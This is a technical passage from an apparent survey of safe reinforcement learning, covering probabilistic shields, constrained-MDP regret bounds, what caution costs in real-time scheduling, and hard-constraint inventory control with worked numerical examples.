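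Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three simulated tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They used 10 to 20,000 samples per combination of state and action. The basic streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so they used up to 42 million samples for it.

As with soft tasks in scheduling, the shield's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The Pac-Man map has up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins for each position of Pac-Man and the ghost, but the model includes only their positions and directions, which reduces it to 4,624 states.

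With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as happened in a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips. When the pessimistic shields could be built, they stayed within the limit throughout, and as the samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples.

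Selection is one likely reason for these failures. If an action causes a violation 20% of the time, the probability of seeing no violation in ten samples is 0.11. Among 1,000 such actions, about 107 would appear safe, so the shield would block none of them and a learner looking for reward could choose any of them. A pessimistic shield assigns each of these actions a worst-case risk of at least 31%, the upper end of the 95% interval for zero violations in ten samples.

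The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem that the limit holds, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that violates the constraint in 10% of episodes, twice the limit in ordinary Pac-Man, would still complete all 15 without a violation about a fifth of the time.

The samples came from a simulator that allowed any action from any state. A crash there harms nobody, so the study doesn't address how to stay safe while gathering data. The 95% confidence refers to the simulator's probabilities. If these differ from the real machine's, more samples narrow the ranges without making them more accurate for the real machine.

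#### Data near the limit

Lu and Yi also draw their samples from a simulator, but they limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. Their method therefore stores the remaining cost in the state. It computes one set of plausible distributions for each state and action, and uses these sets to check every policy. If the sets all contain the true distributions, the check is valid even for a policy the learner chose after seeing the data, so the learner doesn't need to test each candidate on fresh samples.

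They prove that if the learner has to match policies whose violation probability is below the limit by at least a margin $\rho$, such a check needs a number of samples per state and action proportional to $1/\rho^2$. This leaves out logarithmic factors and the samples needed to estimate rewards. Halving the margin quadruples this part of the requirement, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can avoid this in general. If no policy passes the check, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of choosing the least bad one.

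#### Using old data

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn from records of a policy already in operation, so they need no new experiments. They estimate probability ranges from the records, build a shield from those ranges, and use it while searching for a better policy. In their Pac-Man test, which had about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average result than the unshielded runs as a whole.

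This method can learn only about actions that appear in the records. It is also weaker than a violation budget, because it checks the risk from the current state onward and ignores risks already taken. In the three-stage example, it would permit both risky actions. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe.

### Learning while the system runs

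*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) studies the harder case, in which every sample comes from operating the system. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The learner counts transitions as it acts, and every 1,000 episodes it recomputes the probability ranges and the shield. The default, pessimistic shield permits an action if the worst-case probability of a violation in the next 100 steps is at most 5%. Like the shield for old data, it does not account for past risk, and it falls back on the actions that look safest when no action meets the 5% limit.

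The default ranges come from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They narrow quickly but have no stated confidence level for containing the true value. For example, after 150 violations in 1,000 attempts, a range that starts at 0% to 100% with a prior weight of 10 attempts shrinks to 14.9% to 15.8%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 13% to 17%.

The method explores randomly outside the shield on 5% of steps, so it can't guarantee a limit on violations during training.

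Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. The look-ahead, or number of future steps the shield checks, had a large effect in two of the environments. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger comes later. In the gravity environment, its task is to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows the reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies.

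| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent makes one decision and then follows the road for 100 steps. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road just as it did without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it always chose the safe road. A designer who doesn't know how long after a decision danger can appear can't tell whether a look-ahead is sufficient. Even a long look-ahead limits the risk only for the next part of the run.

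The gravity environment also shows the effect of not knowing the probabilities. Without a shield, 99.2% of the final policies' episodes were unsafe. A shield that used the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the reward was 19.86. The default learned shield was about as safe, at 4.0%, but the reward was only 8.27.

In the aircraft environment, where a plane has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the default shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold, and the shield relied mostly on its fallback rule. Pessimistic shields did not produce safer policies than optimistic ones here. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and keeps learning about it. Other routes may be safer, but they look worse because the agent has hardly tried them.

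### How a cautious shield blocks its own data

Suppose route A causes a violation in 8% of runs and route B in 2%, and the limit is 5%. The learner has used A about 3,000 times, so the range for A's violation rate is 7% to 9%. It has tried B ten times without a violation, so the range for B is 0% to 31%. Neither route meets the limit in the worst case, so the fallback rule chooses A, whose worst case is 9%.

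Every further run on A narrows the range for A and leaves the range for B unchanged. B would need at least 40 attempts without a violation before its worst case fell below 9%, but the shield blocks them. It treats an action that is merely unfamiliar the same as one known to be dangerous. The learner can therefore stay on the worse route indefinitely.

Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect when they restricted random exploration to permitted actions. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five environments, including gravity.

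Point estimates can cause the same problem if they start from a cautious assumption. One of the estimators in the study initially treats all possible outcomes of an action as equally likely. An untried action with two possible outcomes, one of them a violation, therefore starts with an estimated risk of 50%. In the antlion environment, where an ant must walk around a predator, an agent using this estimator hardly left its starting area.

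Yang and colleagues proved that learning under hard constraints faces a similar obstacle. A probabilistic limit allows more ways around it, but most involve some risk. An optimistic shield permits unfamiliar actions until there is evidence against them, so some of the actions tried early on will be too dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with such a shield and tightening it gradually, but they have not tested this.

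Violation budgets also permit the occasional random trial that Liaw and Plaut describe for limits on average damage. The experiments in *Robust Shielding* did not try this. With a 5% limit on the probability of a violation and a completely safe alternative, the controller can take an unknown action in one randomly chosen run out of 20. The permitted share rises as data accumulate, reaching one run in six if the action's worst-case probability of a violation falls to 30%. Because the learner recomputes the probability ranges as it goes, it needs confidence intervals that remain valid under repeated checking.

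This exploration stays within the limit but can still do harm. Collecting the first 70 samples takes about 1,400 runs, and if the action is as dangerous as possible, all 70 end in a violation. The controller also can't try the unknown action at all if even the safest policy has a violation probability of 5%, because that leaves no slack for exploration.

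## What caution costs

The best safe scheduler in the two-task example has a mean cost of 2, while a scheduler that ignores the hard deadline has a mean cost of 0. In a real system, a gap like this can come from the deadline itself, from a safety rule that blocks harmless schedules, or from probabilities the scheduler has not yet learned. Each has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately.

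### Splitting the cost

Four mean costs are enough to separate the sources. All of them count only soft penalties:

- $J_{\text{free}}$ is the lowest cost when nobody enforces the hard deadlines;
- $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest cost of any scheduler that is safe in the real system;
- $J_{\text{rule}}$ is the lowest cost of any scheduler that the safety rule in use permits;
- $J_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of the scheduler as it actually ran.

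The total cost of caution is then

$$J_{\text{run}}-J_{\text{free}}=\underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}}-J_{\text{free}})}_{\text{constraint}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{rule}}-J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{narrow safe set}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{run}}-J_{\text{rule}})}_{\text{unknown model}} .$$

In the two-task example, the constraint imposes a cost of 2 per tick. A safety rule that reserves the processor for the hard task raises the cost by 4/3 to 10/3, the value that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give for the schedule that never runs the soft job. Not knowing the probabilities adds no cost here, because the same schedules are best for every probability.

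One useful measure of the constraint's burden is the soft penalty it adds for each miss it prevents. Without the deadline, the hard job would be late in 60% of rounds. Preventing these 0.6 misses per round adds 6 in soft penalties, or 10 per miss, which is equivalent to one late soft job for each miss prevented. In the earlier variant with a three-tick deadline, a hard job that needs 3 ticks once in a billion rounds makes every soft job late, so each prevented miss adds 10 billion in penalties. A designer who sees such a figure may want to ask whether the deadline has to be hard.

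### What data can and cannot reduce

Only the loss from not knowing the model shrinks as data accumulate. This loss can be small, as the earlier example shows when we include its second soft task, whose jobs always need 1 tick and carry a penalty of 3. Suppose that jobs of the first soft task are short with probability 0.2. Giving the spare tick to the first task then avoids an average penalty of 2 per round, while giving it to the second avoids 3, so each round used to study the first task adds 1 to the expected penalty. Estimating the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, for an expected total loss of 738. Over one day of millisecond ticks, this adds less than 0.00001 to the mean cost.

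Setting the worst-case bound too high loses far more. In the three-tick variant, stating a maximum of 3 ticks when the true maximum is 2 loses 10 per round, or 288 million a day. The scheduler can't lower the bound, no matter how many jobs are short.

| Source of the cost | What would reduce it | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The hard deadline | a later deadline or a faster processor | no |
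| A simple safety rule | solving the full safety game | no |
| A worst-case bound that is too high | better timing analysis | no |
| Unknown probabilities | more samples | yes |

### Pessimism under an average limit

When the constraint limits an expected cost, data can also reduce the price of staying safe. Suppose the expected cost of an episode must not exceed $L$, and the controller knows a safe policy with expected cost $c_0<L$. It would like to run a better policy whose estimated cost is exactly $L$, but the estimate may be too low by as much as $b$. The controller can toss a weighted coin before each episode and run the safe policy with probability $w$. The expected cost stays within the limit even in the worst case if

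$$w\,c_0+(1-w)(L+b)\le L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\ \ge\ \frac{b}{L-c_0+b}.$$

With $L=10$ and $c_0=8$, an error of 1 requires a weight of 1/3. If more data reduce the error to 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.05.

The total loss follows by adding up these weights. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so suppose that $b=10/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. Suppose also that each episode under the safe policy earns 1 unit less than an episode under the better one. The loss over $K$ episodes is then

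$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{10/\sqrt k}{L-c_0+10/\sqrt k}\ \le\ \frac{10}{L-c_0}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\ \le\ \frac{20\sqrt K}{L-c_0}.$$

| Episode | Error $b$ | Weight of the safe policy | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.33 | about 45 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.048 | about 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about 9,700 |

The total loss keeps growing, but the loss per episode approaches zero. The total loss is larger when the safe policy is closer to the limit. For example, raising $c_0$ from 8 to 9 increases the loss after 10,000 episodes from about 850 to about 1,520.

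Researchers call such a total the regret, here measured against the best policy that satisfies the limit. The calculation explains why, in most results in this area, the regret grows with $\sqrt K$ and is divided by the slack $L-c_0$.

A hard deadline leaves no slack, so the formula gives a weight of 1 for any positive $b$, and the controller must always run the safe policy.

### Algorithms with zero violation

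Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave the first such guarantee for systems with unknown transition probabilities. Earlier algorithms had regret of order $\sqrt K$ but let the total violation grow at the same rate. The new algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy and its expected cost. In each episode it

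1. adds a surcharge to every estimated cost, which is larger for actions it has rarely tried;
2. runs the known safe policy if that policy's own surcharged cost is still above the midpoint between $c_0$ and $L$;
3. otherwise considers all policies whose surcharged cost is at most $L$, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The safe policy has to run alone at first because the surcharges make even that policy look unsafe. After that, the best policy may still appear to break the constraint, so the proof uses the mixture derived above. Some mixture of the best policy and the safe one always passes the check, and the algorithm adds a large enough bonus to uncertain rewards that this mixture looks at least as good as the best policy really is. The policy the algorithm runs looks at least as good as the mixture, so any shortfall in reward must come from errors in the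 estimates, which shrink as the algorithm collects data.

With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP runs stays within the limit. For episodes of $H$ steps in a system with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{L-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

leaving out logarithms and a term for the initial phase that doesn't grow with $K$.

The initial phase can be extremely long. Suppose a system has 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, with the same costs of 8 and 10, and the plan is to run it for a billion episodes at 95% confidence. Even if the safe policy always follows the same path, the paper's surcharge keeps its apparent cost above 9 for about 580 million episodes. The algorithm achieves both zero violation and low regret in the long run, but these constants are far too large for most uses.

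Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the regret to order

$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{L-c_0}\,S\sqrt{AK}.$$

An earlier algorithm, DOPE, had already lowered the dependence on the number of states. Its successor, DOPE+, adds a smaller margin for errors in the transition probabilities. DOPE allowed for the largest possible future cost at every step, but Yu and colleagues use the fact that the costs in one episode can't all vary independently by the maximum amount. They prove that the total variance is at most $2H^2$, whereas adding up the worst variance at each step gives a bound of $H^3$.

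The improvement is largest for long episodes. The main coefficient in the surcharge changes from $2H$ to $8\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. It falls from 200 to 80 for 100 steps but only from 40 to about 36 for 20 steps, and it rises for fewer than 16. In a test with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the constraint.

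### Several goals at once

Li and colleagues extended these guarantees in 2026 to controllers with several goals, such as speed and energy use. Their algorithm really does toss the coin from the derivation. Before each episode it computes the highest plausible cost of the new policy and runs the known safe policy with just enough probability to compensate. At the start it has no data, so it assumes the highest cost possible. With 20 steps that cost at most 1 each, a limit of 10 and a safe cost of 8, the initial weight is

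$$\frac{20-10}{20-8}=\frac56 .$$

To weigh the goals against one another, the algorithm must learn how well a safe policy could do on each goal alone, so it runs one extra episode per goal in every round. A problem with three goals therefore takes four episodes per round, and the policy in every episode must satisfy the constraint. A second version explores before anyone states how important each goal is, and can then compute a policy for any preference without new data.

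The final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, the same rate as average regret per round when total regret is of order $\sqrt T$. However, the main term of the bound grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples it, while the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE+ only double.

If the controller knows a safe policy but not its cost, Li and colleagues have it run that policy until the average observed cost is clearly below the limit. In the 20-step example, at 95% confidence and with a plan covering 100,000 rounds, this takes about 7,150 episodes if the observed average is 8 and about 28,600 if it is 9. Both numbers are much smaller than the 580 million above because this test measures only the total cost of one policy, without a model of the transitions.

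### What "zero violation" covers

In all three papers, zero violation means only that each policy's expected cost stays within the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it.

The coin toss weakens this further. With a weight of 1/3 on the safe policy, the controller may run a policy with an expected cost of 11 in two thirds of its episodes. The mixture's expected cost is exactly 10, even though the policy it runs most often exceeds the limit.

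Li and colleagues also cover what they call stepwise safety, in which each constraint applies to a single step but still limits an expected value. If a step causes one unit of damage with probability 0.1 and the limit is 0.1, the policy is safe by this definition, even though one run in ten does damage.

Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for cases where no safe policy is known. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but episodes below the limit can offset earlier ones above it in that total. The algorithm uses a limit slightly stricter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks over time, and this margin cancels the growth of the estimation errors.

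### Can better algorithms avoid the division by slack?

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gives a largely negative answer for limits on expected cost. It studies systems in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and proves that every safe algorithm can be forced to have a regret of at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}$$

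over $T$ episodes. Here $\rho$ is the Slater margin, the slack of the safest policy available.

The safe policy a controller starts with may have much less slack than the safest one, so the controller can still benefit from finding a better fallback. The paper's algorithm first searches for a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, while keeping every episode feasible with high probability. The length of this search hardly depends on how long the controller will run afterwards.

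Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy has a cost of 8, and another policy has a cost of 2. The largest slack is then 8, so the search finds a policy with a cost of at most 6. With an estimation error of 0.1, the weight on the fallback drops from 0.048 to at most 0.024. Switching fallbacks increases reward in the long run unless the new one yields much less reward than the old one.

### Limits on every step

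Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) study a stricter problem in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. Every transition has an unknown danger value, which the learner can measure only with noise and must keep below a limit at every step.

The LSVI-NEW algorithm first explores within a set of states and actions known to be safe. In each later episode, it estimates the danger of every transition and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then works backward from the last step, permitting an action only if every possible transition has a cautious estimate below the limit and leads to a safe state. This is the safety game again, with cautious estimates in place of known violations. Among the permitted actions, the algorithm prioritizes those that could reveal more about what is safe, including at earlier and later steps.

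With a chosen probability, no step of any episode breaks the limit. That is much stronger than a limit on expected cost, but weaker than a guarantee for every possible run. The regret is of order

$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a transition. The slack $\Delta$ is the limit minus the highest danger value in the known safe set, reduced further by a bound on how much the danger can differ between possible next states.

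Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm can have a regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac{H}{24\Delta^2}\right\}$$

if $K$ is large enough. With 5 features, 20 steps and a million episodes, the first term is about 4,400. The second is only 83 if the slack is 0.1, but 8,300 if it is 0.01. Some dependence on the slack is therefore unavoidable. But the second term doesn't grow with $K$, so this lower bound leaves open whether the growing part of the regret has to be divided by the slack, as it is in the upper bound.

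The algorithm needs to know which next states are possible. If its list leaves out a dangerous state that can occur, the algorithm may end up in that state. If the list includes a dangerous state that can't occur, the algorithm may never be allowed to try the best action, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. The same applies to scheduling, where the scheduler with a bound of 3 ticks instead of 2 loses 10 in every round.

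The guarantee also depends on smoothness. The learner must be able to move from a known safe action toward a better one in small steps, and similar actions must have similar rewards and consequences. This suits a controller that sets a speed or a voltage, but not a scheduler choosing between two jobs, because there is no action halfway between them.

### Exploring aggressively

Without a known safe action, the learner has to find one by trial. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue that it should try uncertain actions early. A violation in the first few episodes can reveal which actions are safe in all later episodes, while a learner that avoids uncertain actions may remain unsure for much longer. A pessimistic shield that blocks the actions it needs data on can prolong uncertainty in the same way.

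Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q-Z\max(\hat g,0),$$

where $Q$ is an optimistic estimate of future reward and $\hat g$ is an optimistic estimate of how far the action exceeds the limit. An unfamiliar action usually has a low $\hat g$ and so incurs little or no penalty. The weight $Z$ rises with each observed violation and is at least $k$ after $k$ episodes. Actions that have proved unsafe therefore become less and less attractive.

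Both the regret and the total violation grow with $\sqrt K$. Ignoring constants, the total violation would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so violations become rarer but don't stop. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in their setting. Their total counts only violations, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones. If the constraint value alternates between 1 above the limit and 1 below it for 100 episodes, a total that allows offsetting would be 0, while theirs would be 50.

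Such an algorithm makes sense when violations do limited harm and no safe fallback exists. It is no use for a hard deadline, where no violation is acceptable and the scheduler already has a safe policy.

Sometimes the limit itself is unknown, like the safe dose of a new drug. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies a learner that estimates the limit and then uses either a strict or a lenient version of the estimate. In both cases, regret and total violation grow with the square root of the number of episodes. The strict version reduces violations but can increase regret.

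### Measuring the cost in a deployment

An operator can measure the cost of caution by comparing the real system with four benchmark schedules in a simulator. Schedules that may miss hard deadlines must stay in the simulator. The table gives the mean costs for the two-task system with a rule that runs only the hard job and for the three-tick variant whose stated bound is one tick too high.

| Schedule | Two-task system | Three-tick variant |
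|---|---|---|
| Best without hard deadlines | 0 | 0 |
| Best safe schedule with the tightest plausible bounds | 2 | 0 |
| Best safe schedule with the stated bounds | 2 | 10/3 |
| Best schedule that the rule in use permits | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| System as it ran | 10/3 | 10/3 |

Each step down the table isolates one cause. The rise from the first row to the second comes from the deadlines. The rise to the third shows how much the operator could save by proving tighter bounds, but doesn't show that those bounds are correct. The rise to the fourth comes from using a simple rule. For earliest deadline first, that rise was 0.2 on one of the small benchmark systems. Any remaining rise comes from learning and imperfect planning.

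The operator can separate the loss due to learning from the loss due to the planner by rerunning the same planner in the simulator, starting with the final estimates. The improvement over the real run is the loss due to learning, and the remaining gap to the fourth row is due to the planner. The loss due to learning is clearer as a total since the start, because an average over a long run makes almost any such loss look negligible.

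In large systems, nobody can compute the best safe schedule. Its cost is at least the cost without hard deadlines, if that is known, and at most the cost of the best safe schedule found so far. The operator can therefore report only that the constraint adds somewhere between zero and the difference between those two costs.

Random variation can hide small differences in mean cost between schedules. In the two-task system, two separate 10,000-round runs of the same safe schedule typically differ by about 0.02. Giving every schedule the same sequence of arrivals and job lengths removes this noise wherever the schedules make the same choices. The sequence has to be drawn from the learned distributions, because a real log doesn't contain the full lengths of jobs the scheduler cut off.

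For a limit on average cost, the operator should also run the known safe policy by itself and record how often the controller falls back on it. Frequent fallback after a long run means that the estimates are still poor or the slack is small. The operator should record actual violations in a separate column, because good performance could hide them if they were added to the soft penalties.

A simulator built from the learned distributions can't reveal errors in those distributions. In the example with two soft tasks, suppose 10 of the first 40 sampled jobs of the first task are short, although the true probability is 0.4. With an estimate of 0.25, favoring the second task looks best in the simulator, and learning appears to have caused no loss. At the true probability, this choice loses 1 per round. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability runs from about 0.13 to 0.41, and at the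 upper end the loss would be 1.1 per round, or 0.37 per tick. Reporting this worst case alongside the simulated result lets the operator see that more samples of the first task could recover up to that amount.

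## A second case: ordering stock

A store that must never run out of a product has the same problem as the scheduler. It has to serve every customer from the first day, before it knows how much people will buy or how long deliveries will take. *The Inventory Problem* (Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952) addressed the learning half of this problem by studying how to order stock when the distribution of demand is unknown.

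Suppose a store's customers want between 0 and 10 units a day. Each morning the store receives deliveries, places an order, and then opens. Each order arrives after a lead time of 1 to 4 days. The inventory position is the stock on hand plus the stock on order, and an order-up-to level (or base-stock level) is a target for that position. For example, a store with a level of 50 that sold 6 units yesterday orders 6 today.

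### The smallest safe level

To be certain of never running out, the store needs a level equal to the largest daily demand times one more than the longest lead time:

$$10\times(4+1)=50 .$$

A position below 50 is unsafe. Suppose the position is 49 after this morning's order, and call today day 0. The store can't order again until day 1, and that order may take four days, so nothing more is certain to arrive before day 5. Until then the store has at most 49 units to sell, but customers may want 10 a day from day 0 to day 4, which is 50 in total.

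A level of 50 is enough. Orders from four or more days ago have all arrived, so at most four orders are outstanding when the store opens. Each replaces one day's sales, which is at most 10 units. So at least 10 of the 50 units are on the shelf, which is enough to meet the day's demand.

On any morning, the safe orders are those that bring the position to 50 or more. As in scheduling, the probabilities don't matter. Here, only the maximum delay and the maximum daily demand do. The store must also start in the safe region, which requires at least 40 units on the shelf on the first morning, because the first order may take four days to arrive. *Least inventory control of multi-storage systems with non-stochastic unknown inputs* (Blanchini, Rinaldi and Ukovich, 1997) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to systems with several stocks, assuming only that each unknown demand or supply lies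 in a known interval.

If the lead time has no upper limit, no stock level is safe. Some test cases in *SabreAgent* (2026), which uses language models to design ordering rules, have lead times of 1, 2, 3 or infinity, with infinity meaning the order never arrives. If every order can disappear, so can any number in a row, and a finite stock eventually runs out.

A wrong bound is often less dangerous here than in scheduling. If 11 customers come on a day when the shelf holds 40 units, the store learns that its assumed maximum demand was too low but still serves everyone. It can raise its target stock level to 55 the next morning, although the extra units may take four days to arrive.

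### The idle stock

With a mean demand of 4 and a mean lead time of 2 days, an average of 4 × 2 = 8 units are on order. The other 42 are on the shelf when the store opens, and 38 are still there when it closes.

If storage is the only cost, keeping the position at exactly 50 is the best safe rule for every demand distribution. Learning then helps the store predict the cost but not reduce it, as in the two-task example. Estimates become useful if each delivery has a fixed charge. The store could order up to 60 and then skip orders until its position falls below 50. Whether the saving on deliveries justifies the extra stock depends on how fast the product sells.

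### When the storeroom is too small

Suppose the storeroom holds only 49 units and must never overflow. The store needs a position of 50, and those units will all be in the room at once if nobody buys anything today and every outstanding order arrives tomorrow morning. So the store can't guarantee both constraints, and the safety game has no safe actions. A fixed lead time of four days wouldn't help, because four days without a sale would have the same effect.

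A room that holds exactly 50 units is enough. In a larger room, the safe orders are those that bring the position to between 50 and the room's capacity.

If the store has room for only 45 units, it could look for a supplier who never takes more than three days to deliver, which lowers the safe level to 40. It could also accept a small risk of running out. For the distributions in the next example, a store with a level of 45 runs out on a given day with a probability of about 3 in $10^{16}$, but a guarantee on every run requires that probability to be zero.

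### An order level based on a quantile

Most stores accept some stock-outs and choose a stock level that is sufficient on, say, 99% of days. Suppose ten regular customers each buy one unit a day with probability 0.4, so daily demand is binomial with mean 4. Lead times of 1, 2, 3 and 4 days have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all purchases and lead times are independent.

Let $X$ be today's demand plus everything on order. At an order-up-to level of $y$, the store runs out if $X>y$. Today's and yesterday's demand always count toward $X$. The demand of two, three and four days ago counts only if the order that replaces it hasn't arrived, which has probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. So $X$ is the demand of $N$ days, where $N$ is 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probability 0.252, 0.514, 0.216 and 0.018. The risk is

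$$\Pr(X>y)=\sum_{n=2}^{5}\Pr(N=n)\,\Pr(\text{demand of } n \text{ days}>y).$$

| Order-up-to level | Average stock at closing time | Chance of running out on a given day | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2.4% | 9 days a year |
| 22 | 10 | 0.83% | 3 days a year |
| 26 | 14 | 0.065% | one day in 4 years |
| 30 | 18 | 0.0025% | one day in 110 years |
| 50 | 38 | 0 | never |

(The calculation assumes that customers wait for missing units. If they go elsewhere instead, the risk is slightly lower, because the store doesn't reorder units it never sold.)

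The lowest level with a stock-out risk below 1% is 22. Using this level instead of 50 reduces idle stock from 38 units to about 10. If storing a unit costs 0.10 a day, the hard constraint adds about 1,020 a year in storage costs and prevents three days with a stock-out, at roughly 340 per day prevented.

The variation in lead times has a large effect on this level. A planner who assumes every delivery takes the average of two days would look at three days of demand and choose a level of 18. The real risk at that level is 6.1%, or 22 days a year, instead of the intended 1%.

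The last unit of the safe level guards against an extremely rare event. A level of 49 fails only if all ten customers buy on five days in a row while the deliveries are slow, which has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$ on a given day. But this figure is correct only if these events are independent. If a storm delayed every truck and sent every customer to the store for a week, levels of 22 and 30 would fail, but a level of 50 would hold.

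As in scheduling, penalties can't replace the constraint in practice. Suppose each unit left at the end of a day costs $h$ and each missing unit costs $p$. Raising the level from $y$ to $y+1$ lowers the expected cost as long as

$$\Pr(X>y)>\frac{h}{p+h}.$$

If the penalty is 99 times the storage cost, the right-hand side is 1% and the cheapest level is 22. The cheapest level reaches 50 only if the penalty exceeds $4\times10^{21}$ times the storage cost.

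### Learning without running out

In the store, the hard constraint helps learning, whereas hard deadlines can hide the lengths of soft jobs. A store with a level of 50 opens every day with at least 10 units, so its sales equal demand and it gets one complete sample of demand a day. It also observes each lead time in full within four days, but it has to label its orders because a later order may arrive before an earlier one.

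The closing stock is $50-X$, so it also shows how any lower level would have performed. A level of 22 would have run out on exactly the days that ended with fewer than 28 units on the shelf.

Values of $X$ from neighboring days share some of the same demand, but values five days apart are independent. To show with 95% confidence that a level chosen in advance carries a daily risk below 1%, the store needs 368 independent values with no failures, based on the Clopper-Pearson interval. At one value every five days, this takes about five years. A level of 22 would pass this test with a probability of 5%, and a level of 26 with a probability of 79%. The store might therefore choose 26 and hold 4 more units than it would if it knew the distributions. It can learn faster by estimating demand and lead times separately, because it can then use data from every day, but it has to assume that the two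 are independent.

### How lost sales hide demand

A store that sometimes runs out of stock can record only its sales, which understate demand. With the same ten customers and 4 units on the shelf each morning, it sells an average of 3.4 units a day, although mean demand is 4. If it mistakes 3.4 for the mean demand and stocks only 3 units, average sales fall to 2.8. Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, warn that such underestimates can keep a store understocked.

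They correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, treating each day that sells out like an interrupted job. Days that sell out at 4 units still can't show how often demand reaches 8. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) distinguishes a learner with only old records, which can't learn about demand beyond what past stock levels revealed, from a learner that still runs the store, which can order more and find out.

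Even many records may not be enough to learn the demand distribution if the manager stocked more on days that looked busy. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives an example in which demand is either 0 or 1. The log shows a demand of 0 on 20% of days and of 1 on another 20%. On the remaining 60% the shelf was empty, so demand is unknown. If the odds of zero demand on those hidden days can differ from the odds on the visible days by a factor of up to 11, the overall share of days with zero demand can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

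In this example, placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit costs 0.20 and a missed sale costs 0.80. If demand is zero on 25% of days, ordering costs 0.35 on average and not ordering costs 0.60. If demand is zero on 75% of days, ordering costs 0.45 and not ordering costs 0.20. The log is consistent with both cases, so either choice may cost 0.25 more than the alternative, and more records of the same kind don't reduce this possible loss. The paper calls the unavoidable loss data debt. A store that never runs out has no days on which demand is hidden, so it has no data debt.

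### What researchers have proved about learning

Most theorems in this area concern stores that may run out, and they bound regret against a benchmark rule.

Agrawal and Jia (2019), in *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions*, study a store with an unknown demand distribution and a fixed, known lead time of $L$ days. With $I$ units on the shelf and a demand of $d$, the day's cost is

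$$h\max(I-d,0)+p\max(d-I,0).$$

The store can't compute this cost when it runs out, because it doesn't know how many sales it lost. Agrawal and Jia subtract $pd$, which is the same for every ordering rule. This leaves $h(I-s)-ps$, where $s$ is the number of units sold, which the store can compute. It can therefore compare two rules without knowing the full cost of either. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that censoring can make it impossible to determine what a policy costs, even when the data are good enough to choose one.

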